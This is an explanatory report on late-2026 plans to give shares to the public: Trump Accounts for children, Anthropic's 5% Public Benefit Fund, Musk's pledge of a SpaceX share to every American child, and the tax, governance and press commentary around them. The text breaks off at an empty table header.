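On October 1, Treasury announced that it had finished automatic enrollment. *Treasury Completes Automatic Enrollment for Trump Accounts* (2026) quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that over 60 million more children now had an account "ready to be claimed". To claim one, a parent or guardian downloads an app, proves their identity and their relationship to the child, and accepts the terms. The balance then moves from the collective trust to an account that the parent manages.

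| | Automatic account, not yet claimed | Claimed account |
|---|---|---|
| Who manages it | Treasury | A parent or guardian |
| Gifts from charities and governments | Yes | Yes |
| Money from family, friends and employers | No | Yes |
| Federal $1,000, if the child qualifies | Only after a parent asks for it | Only after a parent asks for it |

A child can therefore receive a charitable gift without the family doing anything, but a parent must request the government's money. Treasury concluded that the law did not let it make that request on a parent's behalf, so an unclaimed account may be empty.

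### Gifts of cash and gifts of stock

Michael Dell, founder of the computer company Dell, and his wife Susan pledged $6.25 billion, the largest of the early gifts. The pledge pays $250 to each of 25 million children and costs nearly as much as two years of the federal payments. The children must be 10 or under, born too early for the federal $1,000, and living in a ZIP code where the median income is below $150,000 (Lin, 2026, *Elon Musk vows SpaceX share for 'all kids in America every year'*).

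That limit excludes only the richest neighborhoods, since the national median is little more than half as high. It is also based on the neighborhood's income rather than the family's, so a surgeon's daughter in a middle-income ZIP code gets $250, while a cleaner's son in a very wealthy one gets nothing. But sorting children by birth year and address is much easier than checking the finances of 25 million households. The September regulations adopted the same approach, allowing donors to choose a group by birth year and place as long as it includes at least 5,000 children.

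The Dells gave cash, which goes into index funds. Just before the launch, the Treasury Department's *Treasury and IRS to Accept Philanthropic Stock Contributions for Trump Accounts* (2026) announced that the accounts would also accept large gifts of shares in publicly traded companies. This suits donors whose wealth is mostly in one company, because they can donate shares without selling them first.

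In July 2026 Gwynne Shotwell, the president of SpaceX, and her husband Robert pledged to give one SpaceX share to each of more than 2 million children, out of their own holdings. They planned a first distribution in December for children aged 11 to 17 in lower-income areas, whom the Dells' gift had not covered. At the $146.03 closing price before Musk's pledge, 2 million shares would be worth about $290 million, less than a twentieth of the Dells' gift. Musk's promise three months later copied the Shotwells' plan of one share per child but extended it to the whole country.

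Under the September regulations, donated shares must stay in the account for five years or until the growth period ends, whichever comes first. A child born in 2021 who received a share in December 2026 would have to hold it until December 2031, at age 10. The family could then sell it, but the cash would have to stay in the account until January 2039. A teenager born in 2010 who received a share on the same day would have to hold it only until the end of 2027.

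Families can also neither choose nor reject the shares they receive, according to PBS News' *Trump Accounts expand to millions of children, but new rules raise questions* (2026). The rest of the program, by contrast, requires families to spread their own money over a whole index so that one company's failure cannot ruin a child's savings. A child loses nothing by receiving a donated share, even if its price later falls, but would have a safer investment if the donor sold the shares and gave the cash instead.

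### What the accounts might be worth

The calculator on the program's official website shows $1,000 growing to $243,000 by age 55. It shows $13 million for an account that receives the maximum $5,000 a year. Tronco (2026) points out in *Elon Musk urges parents to claim their kids' Trump Accounts* that these figures assume a return of more than 10% a year for 55 years. Financial planners who assumed 7% estimated that the larger account would reach roughly $1.5 million to $2 million.

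Turning $1,000 into $243,000 over 55 years requires an annual return of about 10.5%. The table applies that rate, the planners' 7%, and the roughly 6.1% that the SEED OK deposit earned up to 2021.

| Return per year | $1,000 after 18 years | $1,000 after 55 years |
|---|---|---|
| 10.5% (government calculator) | $6,000 | $243,000 |
| 7% (financial planners) | $3,400 | $41,000 |
| 6.1% (SEED OK deposit) | $2,900 | $26,000 |

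Growth compounds, so a modest difference in the annual rate becomes large over time. The government's assumption gives a little under twice as much as the planners' after 18 years, and almost six times as much after 55.

The government's rate has some basis in history, since American shares have returned around 10% a year before inflation over the past century. But if prices rise by 3% a year, $243,000 in 55 years will buy what about $48,000 buys today. After inflation, the historical return has been closer to 7%, so the planners' figures are a better guide to what the money might buy. Neither set of figures deducts the income tax the owner will owe on withdrawal.

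The rate explains only part of the gap between $13 million and $2 million. Paying in $5,000 a year for 18 years and then leaving the money alone gives about $10 million by age 55 at 10.5%, and about $2.1 million at 7%, so the planners' estimate fits a family that stops contributing when the child grows up. Reaching $13 million requires contributions that grow or continue well into adulthood. Paying in $5,000 every year until 55 comes very close, but few families could afford that, and it would mean contributing $275,000 in total.

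### Effects on the wealth gap

The Treasury Department argues that the accounts will spread share ownership, because many younger and lower-income households have little or no money in the stock market. Automatic enrollment makes this argument much stronger. The College Investor's *Treasury Will Auto-Open Trump Accounts For 68 Million Kids Starting October 1* (2026) reports that about 8.6 million eligible children lived in households with no recorded income or no tax return, and that parents had filed only around 10,000 forms for them. According to the regulations, "children in lower income groups are the biggest beneficiaries" in proportion to their numbers. The Oklahoma results support this for account ownership, and a flat payment does more for a family with no savings than for a rich one.

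Critics respond that an account is worth little without money in it, and that the program lets wealthier families contribute the most. For example, two children born in 2026 might both receive the federal $1,000, but one family can add nothing while the other adds $5,000 a year for 18 years. At a 7% return, the first child would end up with about $3,400 and the second with about $173,000. In Oklahoma, too, better-off families saved more of their own money, although the deposit was the same for every child.

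That gap is not entirely due to Trump Accounts. The richer parents would probably have saved for their child anyway, perhaps in a 529 plan, the type of state-sponsored college savings account used in Oklahoma, where withdrawals for education are free of federal tax. A Trump Account does not offer them an especially generous tax break, since the growth is eventually taxed as ordinary income. Without a Trump Account, the first child would have had nothing. The accounts probably reduce the number of children who own no shares but do little about how unequal the amounts are.

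The stronger objection is that poor families may not get the public money. A flat $1,000 narrows the gap only if they receive it, and middle- and higher-income families signed up at a much higher rate before automatic enrollment. Families who did not file a form then may not file one now, and a baby whose parents never ask for the $1,000 ends up further behind other children than if the program did not exist, because other babies got the money. Congress could fix this by letting Treasury make the payment automatically, as Oklahoma's experiment did with its deposits.

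Employers' contributions have a similar problem. Under regulations that the IRS (2026) proposed in August, a company's program must not favor highly paid employees or their children, but the rule covers only people who work for a company with such a program. A parent who loses that job, to AI or for any other reason, also loses the employer's contributions and will find it harder to replace them.

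## Two announcements in two days: Anthropic's fund and Musk's reply

Shortly before 1 p.m. Eastern time on Sunday, October 18, 2026, Anthropic announced that it was committing shares to a new entity, the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. The company was about a month away from its first sale of shares to the public. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) states, "Subject to stockholder approval, 5% of Anthropic's shares will be committed today".

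ABC News' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026), an Associated Press story, left out that condition, while KSL's *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new public benefit fund*, a Reuters story, included it. According to The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 5% Fund Is Subject to Stockholder Approval* (2026), an article on a machine-written news site, five of six press reports mentioned the condition in the text, but none mentioned it in the headline. The 5% still needed stockholder approval on October 18, according to Anthropic's own wording.

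They had probably done so by October 26, when Anthropic's S-1, the document a company files before listing its shares, became public. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, reports from the filing that Anthropic contributed 846.8 million shares to the fund. That is 5% of about 16.9 billion, the number of shares that would have existed on June 30 if everyone entitled to shares had received them. A company that gives away its own stock usually issues new shares to do so. If Anthropic did, the contribution diluted its existing owners, and someone who held 1% of the company before now holds about 0.95%.

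### A company in place of a charity

The fund is a limited liability company (LLC) that Anthropic wholly owns. The more usual choice is a charity under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code, which must use its money for charitable purposes, can do only limited lobbying, and can't support political candidates. An LLC doesn't have these restrictions. It can give to a food bank, invest in a business, or send money to people who are not poor.

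Anthropic said it wanted to be able to switch between forms of giving, such as large donations to traditional nonprofits and "direct distributions to specific populations." It did not name a population or say whether people would receive cash or shares. It gave the effect of AI on workers as an example of a problem the fund might address. The company had already committed $200 million to studying and dealing with that problem, but thought the pace of AI might call for something bolder. Work that also has commercial value, such as safety research and discounts for nonprofits, stays inside the main company.

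Since the law would let an LLC spend money on politics, Anthropic promised that none of the Anthropic shares in the fund would go to lobbying or political giving in any country. The promise does not cover the rest of the company's money. Canelakes reports that Anthropic gave $40 million in 2026 to Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards.

The drawback of this flexibility is that the shares remain under Anthropic's control until the fund gives them away. Unlike a donor to a charity, who can't take back a gift, the sole owner of an LLC can generally change its purpose or close it, unless the LLC's governing documents prevent this. Anthropic said it would publish details of the fund's governance and structure in the coming months, along with a report on progress toward its mission, according to KSL.

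### How the fund could grow

Anthropic's board can add another 2% of the company's shares to the fund for every 50% increase in the company's value above a baseline. Anthropic did not disclose the baseline on October 18. The rule is also ambiguous, as The Stochastic Parrot pointed out, because each 50% increase could be measured from the original baseline or from the value at the previous step.

Suppose the baseline is $1 trillion, the board agrees to every addition, and the fund gives nothing away. The first addition comes at $1.5 trillion on either reading. The second comes at $2 trillion if each step is half the baseline, or at $2.25 trillion if each step is half the previous threshold.

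| Value of the company | Fund's stake if each step is half the baseline | Fund's stake if each step builds on the last |
|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | 5% ($50 billion) | 5% ($50 billion) |
| $1.5 trillion | 7% ($105 billion) | 7% ($105 billion) |
| $2 trillion | 9% ($180 billion) | 7% ($140 billion) |
| $3 trillion | 13% ($390 billion) | 9% ($270 billion) |

In this example, a 50% rise in the company's value more than doubles the value of the fund. The first addition would cost the other owners $30 billion, by which time the company would have gained $500 billion in value.

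The share price needed for the first addition also depends on the baseline. TechCrunch later reported that the baseline was $83, the price at which Anthropic sold its shares to the public on November 18. Canelakes writes that the first addition would therefore come at about $124.50. The stock closed at $87.64 on November 23 and would have to rise another 42% to reach that price. Anthropic's last private funding round had valued its shares at about $59. With that as the baseline, the first addition would have come at about $88, which the stock exceeded on its first day of trading, when it closed at $97.17.

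Even then, the board could decline to add anything. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes an unusual arrangement in which the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company, can elect and remove a majority of the directors, so those directors don't depend on the votes of the investors who would bear the cost of an addition. An LLC belonging to the seven cofounders has 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally, including the election of the other directors. People who buy Anthropic shares on the stock market have little say in the Trust's choices or in the stockholder votes.

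### From 5% to 20%

Anthropic also said that roughly 20% of its shares would go to the public good, a figure some reports gave alongside the 5%. According to ABC News, the 20% covers the fund and two older programs. The cofounders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and Anthropic matches shares donated by employees, about half of whom take part. For a pledge of 100 shares, Anthropic adds 300 for longer-serving employees and 100 for newer ones.

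Later filings make it possible to check Anthropic's rough total. According to *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026), the cofounders hold about 1.69 billion shares. That is about 10% of the company on the June 30 count, so their 80% pledge comes to about 8%. Using a price of $95 a share, TechCrunch estimated that employees had pledged $23 billion of stock and that Anthropic would add about $53 billion in matches. Together these come to about 800 million shares, or 4.7%. Adding the fund's 5% brings the total to just under 18%, which is reasonably close to Anthropic's figure given that the employee numbers are an outside estimate.

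The cofounders' promises make up the largest part of this total and are the least secure. According to Anthropic's filing, they are voluntary and revocable, and the cofounders have not decided when or to whom they will give. Without these promises, the total falls to less than 10%. The employees' shares are closer to reaching charities, but a lockup prevents many employees from selling or giving away most of their stock until spring 2027. Some of those shares will go into donor-advised funds, which are charitable giving accounts with no deadline for passing the money on.

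### Musk's reply and his pledge

Musk answered Anthropic on X a few hours after the announcement, writing, "I recommend giving the shares directly to the public." He was advising Anthropic, although Deutscher (2026), in *Elon Musk, Anthropic pledge to give away billions of dollars in shares*, treats the post as a description of Musk's own plan. The identification number of each X post encodes when it was posted, and the links in Deutscher's article put the reply at about 4:15 p.m. Eastern time on Sunday and Musk's own pledge at about 3:50 a.m. on Monday.

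At the last private price, the fund's shares were worth about $50 billion. If Anthropic had taken the advice and divided them equally among some 340 million Americans, each person would have received about two and a half shares worth $147 in total, which happened to be almost exactly the price of one SpaceX share at the time.

In the second post, Musk promised to give "every kid in America" one of his SpaceX shares in 2027 and added, "This will be the first of many." He may have meant that he would give more shares in later years, or that other donors would follow.

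The Associated Press worked out the cost that morning, in a story that ABC News carried. It took the 73 million or so people under 18 in the United States and the SpaceX closing price from the previous Friday:

73 million × $146.03 = about $10.66 billion

Deutscher used 72 million children and got $10.5 billion. Either way, Musk would be giving up about 1.5% of his roughly 4.8 billion shares.

Musk promised a number of shares rather than an amount of money, so the value of the gift depends on the share price. Nobody could know in October what the gift would be worth in 2027. Every $10 change in the share price changes its value by $730 million. At the June peak of about $226, the 73 million shares would have been worth $16.5 billion.

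### What Musk left open

Musk gave no further details that day. He did not say whether "every kid in America" meant citizens or all residents, or on what date a child had to be under 18. About 4 million Americans turn 18 each year and about 3.6 million are born. If everyone who was a child at any time in 2027 qualified, there would be nearly 77 million recipients, and the gift would cost over $500 million more at the October price.

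He also didn't say how the shares would reach the children. Around midday on Monday, he thanked the technology investor Brad Gerstner "for helping enable this", Deutscher reports. Gerstner was central to creating Trump Accounts, so Musk probably had those accounts in mind. Using them would make the children easier to reach, since Treasury had automatically enrolled over 60 million of them by October 1. The gift would also be subject to the program's rules, including those that require a Social Security number and limit when a family can sell a donated share. It might miss teenagers who turn 18 in 2027, because their accounts' growth period ends on December 31, 2026.

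The timing was just as vague. Musk could keep the promise with a gift in January or in December, but the share price could be very different in those two months. He also did not say whether he would give the shares personally, through his foundation or under a written agreement with the Treasury. He enlarged the pledge in late November.

### The two designs compared

The table compares the plans as Anthropic and Musk had described them by the end of October 19.

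| | Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | Musk's pledge |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Anthropic, whose board controls any additions | Musk |
| Who receives | Nonprofits or "specific populations", still to be chosen | Every child in the United States |
| When | No date | During 2027 |
| Who bears the cost | Anthropic's stockholders, if it issues new shares | Musk |
| If the share price rises | The shares gain value and the board may add more | The shares gain value but their number stays the same |
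| If the share price falls | The shares lose value | The shares lose value |

Musk's plan leaves him very little discretion over who benefits. A child in a rich suburb gets the same share as a child in a homeless shelter, and nobody has to apply. Anthropic kept that choice for itself, so it can give larger amounts to fewer people. If it divided $50 billion among a million people who had lost their jobs, each would get $50,000. But it would first have to choose the million, and people it left out could reasonably ask why a company should decide.

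The two plans could overlap, because Anthropic's reference to direct distributions leaves room for gifts to individuals, even something like the gift Musk recommended. *Anthropic silent on whether it will distribute shares to Americans* (Sorace, Nitzberg and Kazin, 2026) reported on Monday afternoon that the company had not said whether it would make such a gift.

Neither plan gives its recipients a legal claim, and Musk's record is some reason for caution. Deutscher writes that Musk pledged $1 billion to OpenAI soon after its launch in 2015 but gave $38 million. Musk's foundation had more than $14 billion in assets at the end of 2025, but had reportedly failed to give away the required minimum for four years. But he made this promise publicly to the parents of 73 million children, and anyone can check in 2027 whether the shares have arrived.

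Anthropic's commitment is somewhat firmer. By late October, the company had reported the contribution in a securities filing, where a false statement can lead to investor lawsuits and action by regulators. As a public benefit corporation, it must also balance its stockholders' financial interests against its stated public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. But under Delaware law, only stockholders can sue to enforce that balance, so a laid-off worker whom the fund passed over would have no stronger a claim than a child who never received a SpaceX share. Anthropic has also set no date for giving anything away, which would make it hard to show that it had broken its promise.

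The link to the share price also affects how well each plan would protect people against AI. If AI companies become far more valuable because their products replace workers, Anthropic's fund grows just as more people need help, and the board can enlarge it further. A SpaceX share offers some of the same protection because the company has an AI business, but its price also depends on rockets and satellites. The child who receives the share bears the risk of a fall in its price for as long as it stays in the account. A worker paid in cash from Anthropic's fund would not bear that risk after the payment, although an earlier fall in Anthropic's stock would leave less to pay out.

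## How commentators read the pledge in October and early November

Commentators disagreed about what kind of gift Musk had promised. Some saw the pledge and Anthropic's fund as an early form of universal income or a way to make ordinary people part-owners of AI. Others saw conventional philanthropy with a good deal of self-interest. Most commentators wrote within two days of the pledge, and several discussed Musk and Anthropic together even when an argument applied to only one of them.

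### A step toward universal income

The question of universal income first came up in France, in an article about Anthropic. In *Anthropic veut partager une partie de la richesse de l’IA*, Imperatrice (2026) asked in the headline whether Anthropic's fund was a step toward "revenu universel" (universal income). The technology site Numerama published the article on October 19 at 10:49 a.m. Paris time, about an hour after Musk promised shares to children. But Imperatrice's summary discusses Musk's advice to Anthropic the day before, to give its shares directly to the public, so the headline is not a verdict on the child pledge.

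Imperatrice raised the subject because Anthropic had mentioned both AI's risks to jobs and possible payments to particular groups. Such payments are not universal, though, and according to Imperatrice's summary, the plans reopen the debate but do not yet guarantee anything.

In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had also described a quite different way to provide a basic income. *Anthropic pledges $200 million to research AI's economic impact* (Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press story, reports on an essay in which he proposed "mechanisms such as universal basic income" if AI permanently lowered the demand for labor. He suggested funding it with taxes on "relevant companies" or a higher capital gains tax. Legislators would set the payment and collect the money. A fund whose owner picks the recipients could help some people in the meantime, but making it larger would not turn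 it into Amodei's plan.

On October 21, the Chinese technology site 爱范儿 discussed Musk's phrase "universal high income" in an article on the media company Phoenix's platform for outside contributors. The headline accuses Musk of "drawing a cake", a Chinese idiom for making empty promises. The article distinguishes universal high income from UBI, which it describes as protection for people who lose or change jobs.

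爱范儿 also argues that the share gifts serve an economic purpose. If robots produce goods much faster than the money supply grows, prices fall, and companies may struggle to find customers with money to spend. Gifts from AI companies would give people that money and keep the cycle of spending going.

Musk's gift could hardly do that in 2027 if the shares went into Trump Accounts, where most families could not yet spend the money. Even if every child could sell on the first day and spend the proceeds, the $10.5 billion would equal about 0.03% of annual American output. The article also wrongly says that Anthropic's stockholders had already approved the fund when the company announced it and, in one place, that Tesla is giving away the shares.

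The 爱范儿 article seems to doubt the vision. It points out that 5% of Anthropic's shares is not cash and gives no ordinary person any Anthropic stock. It also connects Musk's forecast of at least a billion humanoid robots within ten years to the robot he is about to launch. Near the end, it quotes an online joke that dogs met a superior intelligence some 20,000 years ago and now mostly live well without working. But a dog's comfort depends entirely on its owner, and a person who lives on gifts from AI companies would be in much the same position.

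The accounts are a better argument for calling the pledge a step toward universal income. Once the government has an account for nearly every child, a donor or Congress can pay into all of them, and do so again the next year. Musk's remark that this would be "the first of many" fits this argument. But the accounts only provide a way to deliver money. A regular income also needs a regular source of money, and in October nobody had offered one.

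### Ownership in place of checks

Peter Diamandis, founder of the XPRIZE Foundation, which runs technology competitions, made the fullest case for the gifts as a new kind of ownership. In a November 2 newsletter article, *You're Going to Own a Piece of AI*, Diamandis (2026) called the October announcements the first serious attempt to give ordinary Americans a piece of the AI economy. He also calculated that Musk's gift and Anthropic's fund together equal only about two days of American pay.

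He valued Musk's gift at $10.5 billion. For Anthropic's, he took 5% of $1.5 trillion, the lower end of the valuations in the press at the time, which is $75 billion. Americans earned $15.7 trillion in wages and benefits in 2025, or $43 billion a day. So the sum is:

($10.5 billion + $75 billion) ÷ $43 billion = 1.99 days

The arithmetic is right, and the pay figure is plausible. Employees' 49.6% share of a $33 trillion economy in the third quarter of 2026 comes to $16.4 trillion a year, a little more than the 2025 total. The weakest input is Anthropic's value, which nobody knew before the shares started trading. The table repeats the calculation with other values.

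| Value of Anthropic's 5% | Both gifts together | Days of pay |
|---|---|---|
| $50 billion (last private share price) | $60.5 billion | 1.4 |
| $70 billion (price in the November share sale) | $80.5 billion | 1.9 |
| $75 billion (Diamandis's figure) | $85.5 billion | 2.0 |
| $100 billion (company worth $2 trillion) | $110.5 billion | 2.6 |

Diamandis counts calendar days, and his pay total includes benefits such as employers' health insurance contributions, which don't appear in paychecks. Using about 260 working days would lower his result from 2.0 days to 1.4, and leaving out benefits would raise it, but the result would stay under a week in every case.

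Diamandis concludes that Americans need assets that grow. "A paycheck gets spent. Shares compound," he writes. He expects the government to respond to future unrest by sending everyone $3,000 a month, as it sent each eligible adult a total of $3,200 in three rounds during the pandemic. He calls this the renter's path because the recipients own nothing afterward. He is right that it would be expensive. Sending these checks to the 269.8 million adults he counts would cost $9.7 trillion a year, close to 30% of the economy's output.

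The slogan's weakness is that shares compound only while their owner keeps them. A parent who has lost a job and has rent due would have to sell, and would then own nothing either. Ownership works best for people who already have an income, and the job losses that worry Diamandis would first take that income away.

He compares the gifts with the Homestead Act of 1862, under which the federal government gave settlers 160-acre parcels. About 1.6 million claims succeeded, covering 270 million acres, or 10% of the land in the United States. But unlike a SpaceX share, a homestead also gave a family work, since they could live on the land and grow food from the first season.

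The amounts aren't comparable either. *Elon Musk promet une action de SpaceX*, an article on the French programmers' site Developpez, gives the company's value in its headline as about $2 trillion, which would make Musk's gift about 0.5% of SpaceX. The government of the 1860s had land to give away largely because it had taken that land from Native Americans. For a modern version on the same scale, the state would need some way to acquire the shares.

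Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a compulsory public stake in AI companies, which Diamandis mentions. Under Sanders's bill, a public fund would acquire half of each major AI company in a single step. Sanders estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion, about 80 times the value of the two gifts, and could initially pay every American over $1,000 a year. Paying $1,000 to some 340 million people would cost $340 billion, or a little under 5% of the fund, close to the share Alaska draws from its own. Anyone persuaded by Diamandis's numbers has at least as much reason to support a compulsory stake as to wait for more donors.

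Politicians in Washington were already discussing a public stake in AI. According to Huamani, Sam Altman had met Sanders by June to discuss one, and President Trump told reporters that he would meet AI executives about "giving back" to the public. Trump predicted the public would become "very rich" and the idea would be very popular. On October 21, two days after Musk's pledge, Trump wrote that companies building data centers should pay a "dividend" to the surrounding community or the people in it, but he named no amount.

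The pledge adds a practical test to the ownership argument. Diamandis quotes Alex Wissner-Gross, with whom he discusses AI on a podcast, as saying that America has never developed the capacity for "universal basic equity". Governments have long taxed incomes and mailed checks, but they have never moved shares into 72 million accounts. If the transfer works, a later and larger program could use the same method, whoever pays for it.

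### Philanthropy and reputation

Brad Gerstner, the investor behind Trump Accounts, called Musk's promise "the largest philanthropic gift in history", according to Diamandis. It isn't the largest by value, though it may be by number of recipients. Warren Buffett's 2006 promise of stock, most of it to the Gates Foundation, was worth more than $30 billion at the time, and Anthropic's fund was worth several times as much as Musk's gift. Chamath Palihapitiya, another technology investor, preferred Anthropic's plan and called it the better version of the Giving Pledge, in which very rich people promise to give away most of their wealth but set their own timetable.

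In *AI Philanthropy*, an October 20 column for the Indian magazine Open, Pillai (2026) asked why companies in a young and highly competitive industry, most of them struggling to make a profit, would give anything away. His answer was "reputation management". He argued that AI companies expect to put many people out of work, their data centers use up local resources, and they know much of the public will come to hate them. He saw nothing wrong with the gifts, but advised people to take the money without being too thankful, because they are already giving up other things in return. Pillai (2026) returned to the donors' motives five days later in *The Fine Print of AI Philanthropy*.

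Pillai mentions protests against data centers in places from Thane, near Mumbai, to Memphis, Tennessee, where Musk's AI business built its largest early data center. Under the pledge, a child who lives beside that data center gets the same single share as a child in Vermont, so the gift does not compensate the people who bear the local burdens. Trump's idea of a community dividend is aimed more directly at them.

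The French columnist Hugues Serraf treats the pledge more lightly. In Atlantico's *Distribution d actions SpaceX aux écoliers* (2026), published on October 20, he writes that Christmas has come in October and that Musk is teaching 72 million American children about capitalism. The summary leaves open whether the pledge is "XXL" philanthropy or a publicity stunt. Serraf notes that Musk has signed the Giving Pledge, and a photo caption has Musk reassuring his friends that he'll still have a little left.

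The same suspicion appeared in American coverage. In *Musk pledges SpaceX share giveaway to every US child*, a short piece for the news site Semafor, also on October 20, Rao (2026) described the pledge as the latest attempt by AI industry leaders to win over an increasingly skeptical public. This is believable given polls such as the Pew survey Diamandis cites, in which 71% of American adults expected AI to mean fewer jobs over the next two years.

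The design of Musk's gift also fits the theory. Roughly 10 million American children live below the official poverty line. If Musk had divided the same 72 million shares among them, each would have received about seven, worth around $1,000. That would have done more for the children who need it most, but it would have given six out of seven families no reason to thank him. The design doesn't prove his motive, though, because a rule that includes every child is simple to run, and supporters of basic income favor universal payments for that reason.

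Reputation is at best part of the reason for the giving at Anthropic. AFP's *From Carnegie to Claude* (2026) compares the likely gifts from AI fortunes with those of the steel magnate Andrew Carnegie, and reports that many people at Anthropic, including founders, are closely connected to effective altruism. Donors in this movement try to measure what their money achieves, and they often choose global health or AI safety. People who held these views before the public turned against AI would probably have given away a lot of money anyway. Their beliefs do less to explain why the company announced a fund a month before selling shares to the public.

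### Patches on a larger problem

The American technology journalist Lance Ulanoff argues that both gifts avoid the real issues, which he lists as job loss, low-quality AI content, data centers, and AI that copies and improves itself. In *Elon Musk's stock grants and Anthropic's public fund are band-aids*, an October 20 opinion piece in TechRadar, he writes that the heads of the companies have come up with "cold, hard cash" instead of dealing with these issues.

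Ulanoff's main point holds for most of his list, although neither donor had offered cash to the public. A share in a child's account does nothing about badly behaved AI or a noisy data center. Job loss is different because money helps someone who has lost a wage. The objection there is that $146 is too little and goes to the wrong age group. A donation also doesn't stop a company from supporting other remedies. In June Amodei had asked for better data on the jobs AI displaces, incentives to slow the losses, and a tax-funded income.

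In *Las grandes fortunas de Silicon Valley proponen parches económicos*, published in the Spanish newspaper Público on October 25, Crespí Ferrer (2026) likewise described the gifts as patches meant to "anesthetize" social discontent. According to the article's summary, the promises came weeks before Californians were to vote on taxing billionaires. The measure proposed a one-time 5% tax on the wealth of people worth more than $1 billion who were living in California on January 1, 2026, with most of the money going to health care.

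Neither gift was much use for avoiding that tax. Musk moved to Texas in 2020, so he would not have owed it. Anthropic's cofounders hold shares worth about $140 billion at the November sale price, and would have owed about $7 billion in total if they all lived in California. The fund reduced their fraction of the company by about 5%, so a founder with $20 billion in stock would have given up $1 billion to pay $50 million less in tax.

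The donors might still have hoped that generosity would make voters less keen on taxing the rich, but the evidence for this is the timing, which has other explanations. Anthropic was about to go public and needed its existing stockholders to approve the fund, and new investors would have objected to learning about a 5% gift after they had bought shares. Musk was responding to Anthropic. Amodei's support for taxing AI companies is also hard to reconcile with a plan to avoid taxes altogether, although a tax on companies would not fall on him in the way that a wealth tax would. Whether the measure passed or failed, the result could not show what the donors intended.

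Crespí Ferrer's comparison between gifts and taxes is useful even if the timing was a coincidence. At $146.03 a share, Musk's SpaceX stake was worth about $700 billion. Taxing that stake alone once at California's proposed rate would raise $35 billion, more than three times the value of his gift. Legislators or voters would decide how to spend the money. But a tax that size might force him to sell or borrow against a large block of shares, and he could avoid a state tax by living elsewhere, as he already does.

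### The $7 billion tax saving

Two law professors made more specific objections in *Who will Anthropic and Elon Musk's philanthropic plans benefit?* (2026), Samantha Fields's October 20 report for the American public radio program Marketplace. One of them, Ray Madoff of Boston College, said that Musk could save about $7 billion in tax if he gives the shares "through a charitable vehicle". She thought he and SpaceX would gain more from the plan than anyone who receives a share, and that $150 of stock would do nothing for anybody.

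The saving comes from how American law treats gifts of stock. Suppose Musk paid almost nothing for a share, has owned it for more than a year and gives it to a charity when it is worth $146.

1. He can deduct the full market price from his taxable income, even though he never paid tax on the increase in value. For people in the highest tax bracket, the law has limited the benefit to 35 cents per dollar since 2026, so this saves him up to $51.
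2. He also avoids the tax he would have paid on the gain if he had sold the share. The top federal rate is 23.8%, which saves him about $35.

The two savings add up to $86 per share, or 59% of its price, and about $6.2 billion for 72 million shares. Marketplace gives no breakdown of Madoff's larger figure, but the saving on the federal estate tax, which takes up to 40% of what very rich people leave to their heirs, would more than account for the difference. If the total saving reached $7 billion, other taxpayers would in effect be covering about $97 of each $146 share.

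Musk could well save much less. A donor can deduct gifts of appreciated stock only up to 30% of his income each year, or 20% if they go to a private foundation like Musk's, and can carry the unused part forward for five years. To use the whole $10.5 billion deduction, Musk would need a total income of about $35 billion over six years, or more than $52 billion if he used the foundation. Most of his wealth is in unsold shares, whose growth does not count as income. With an income of $1 billion a year, he could deduct $1.8 billion in all and save about $630 million. But his income is occasionally enormous, as in 2021, when he said he would pay more than $11 billion in tax after exercising stock options. The second saving counts only if he would otherwise have sold the shares.

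Even at $7 billion, Musk would end up about $3.5 billion poorer than if he had made no gift. Madoff's claim that he gains more than any single child is true only if one counts the tax saving and the publicity but not what he gave up.

Madoff's figure also depends on her condition, and Musk said nothing on October 19 that met it. If he gave the shares directly to families, he would get no deduction, because the law does not treat a gift to an individual as charity, however poor the person is. He would probably owe no gift tax either, because anyone can give up to $19,000 a year to each of any number of people. He would save only the tax on the gain, at most $2.5 billion, and the children would take over his low purchase price for tax purposes.

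But the Trump Account rules make a charitable vehicle likely. A private donor who wants to use the program to reach a whole group of children must give through a charity or a government body, and a gift to either can qualify for the deduction. Musk's thanks to Gerstner suggested he would give this way.

Steven Dean of Boston University criticized Anthropic, telling Marketplace that because the company chose an LLC over a foundation, it doesn't have to give anything away and could take everything back. The law requires a foundation to pay out about 5% of its assets a year, which would be $2.4 billion on the $48 billion that Pillai gives as the fund's value. Dean thought even that requirement was low.

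He is right about the law, and Anthropic's promise to publish a progress report is a weak substitute for a required payout. But the tax rules partly address his objection. A company and an LLC it wholly owns normally count as one for tax purposes, so Anthropic gets no deduction for moving shares to the LLC. It can claim one only when the fund gives something to a charity. A donor to a foundation, by contrast, gets the deduction at once, even though the money may not reach anyone who needs it for many years.

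### French, Indian and American coverage

Redistribution came up more readily in French headlines than in American ones. In *Elon Musk et Anthropic s'engagent à redistribuer les richesses générées par l’IA*, an article for the technology site 01net, Olcina (2026) described both plans as redistribution, including the child pledge. French readers already knew of the *revenu universel* because the Socialist candidate Benoît Hamon had made it the center of his 2017 presidential campaign. But other French writers were as suspicious as Semafor. Begeek's *Anthropic met 5% de ses actions de côté pour calmer la crise* (2026) called the fund a very political announcement during a crisis of trust in AI, and the Developpez article linked Musk's pledge to growing scrutiny of technology companies.

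Much of the coverage in Indian newspapers came from foreign news agencies. The Deccan Chronicle ran Bloomberg's *Elon Musk Says He’ll Gift SpaceX Shares to ‘Every Kid in America’* (2026). The New Indian Express carried AP's *Elon Musk pledges a share of his SpaceX company* (2026) and, a week later, the AFP story on Carnegie. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic, Musk outline dueling approaches to AI-era philanthropy* (2026) is probably agency copy as well, since its summary begins with an agency-style label and its headline uses the American spelling "dueling".

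Indian outlets also published their own articles. Business Today published the explainer *Anthropic commits 5% of its shares to public benefit fund* (2026) about two hours before Musk's pledge and tagged it "wealth sharing" and "corporate social responsibility". The technology desk of the Malayalam-language newspaper Mathrubhumi (2026) linked the pledge to the harm AI may do to society. Its headline values the gift at 1,066 crore dollars ($10.66 billion), the same total that the Associated Press had reached two days earlier.

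| Outlet | Country | Origin | Main description of the gifts |
|---|---|---|---|
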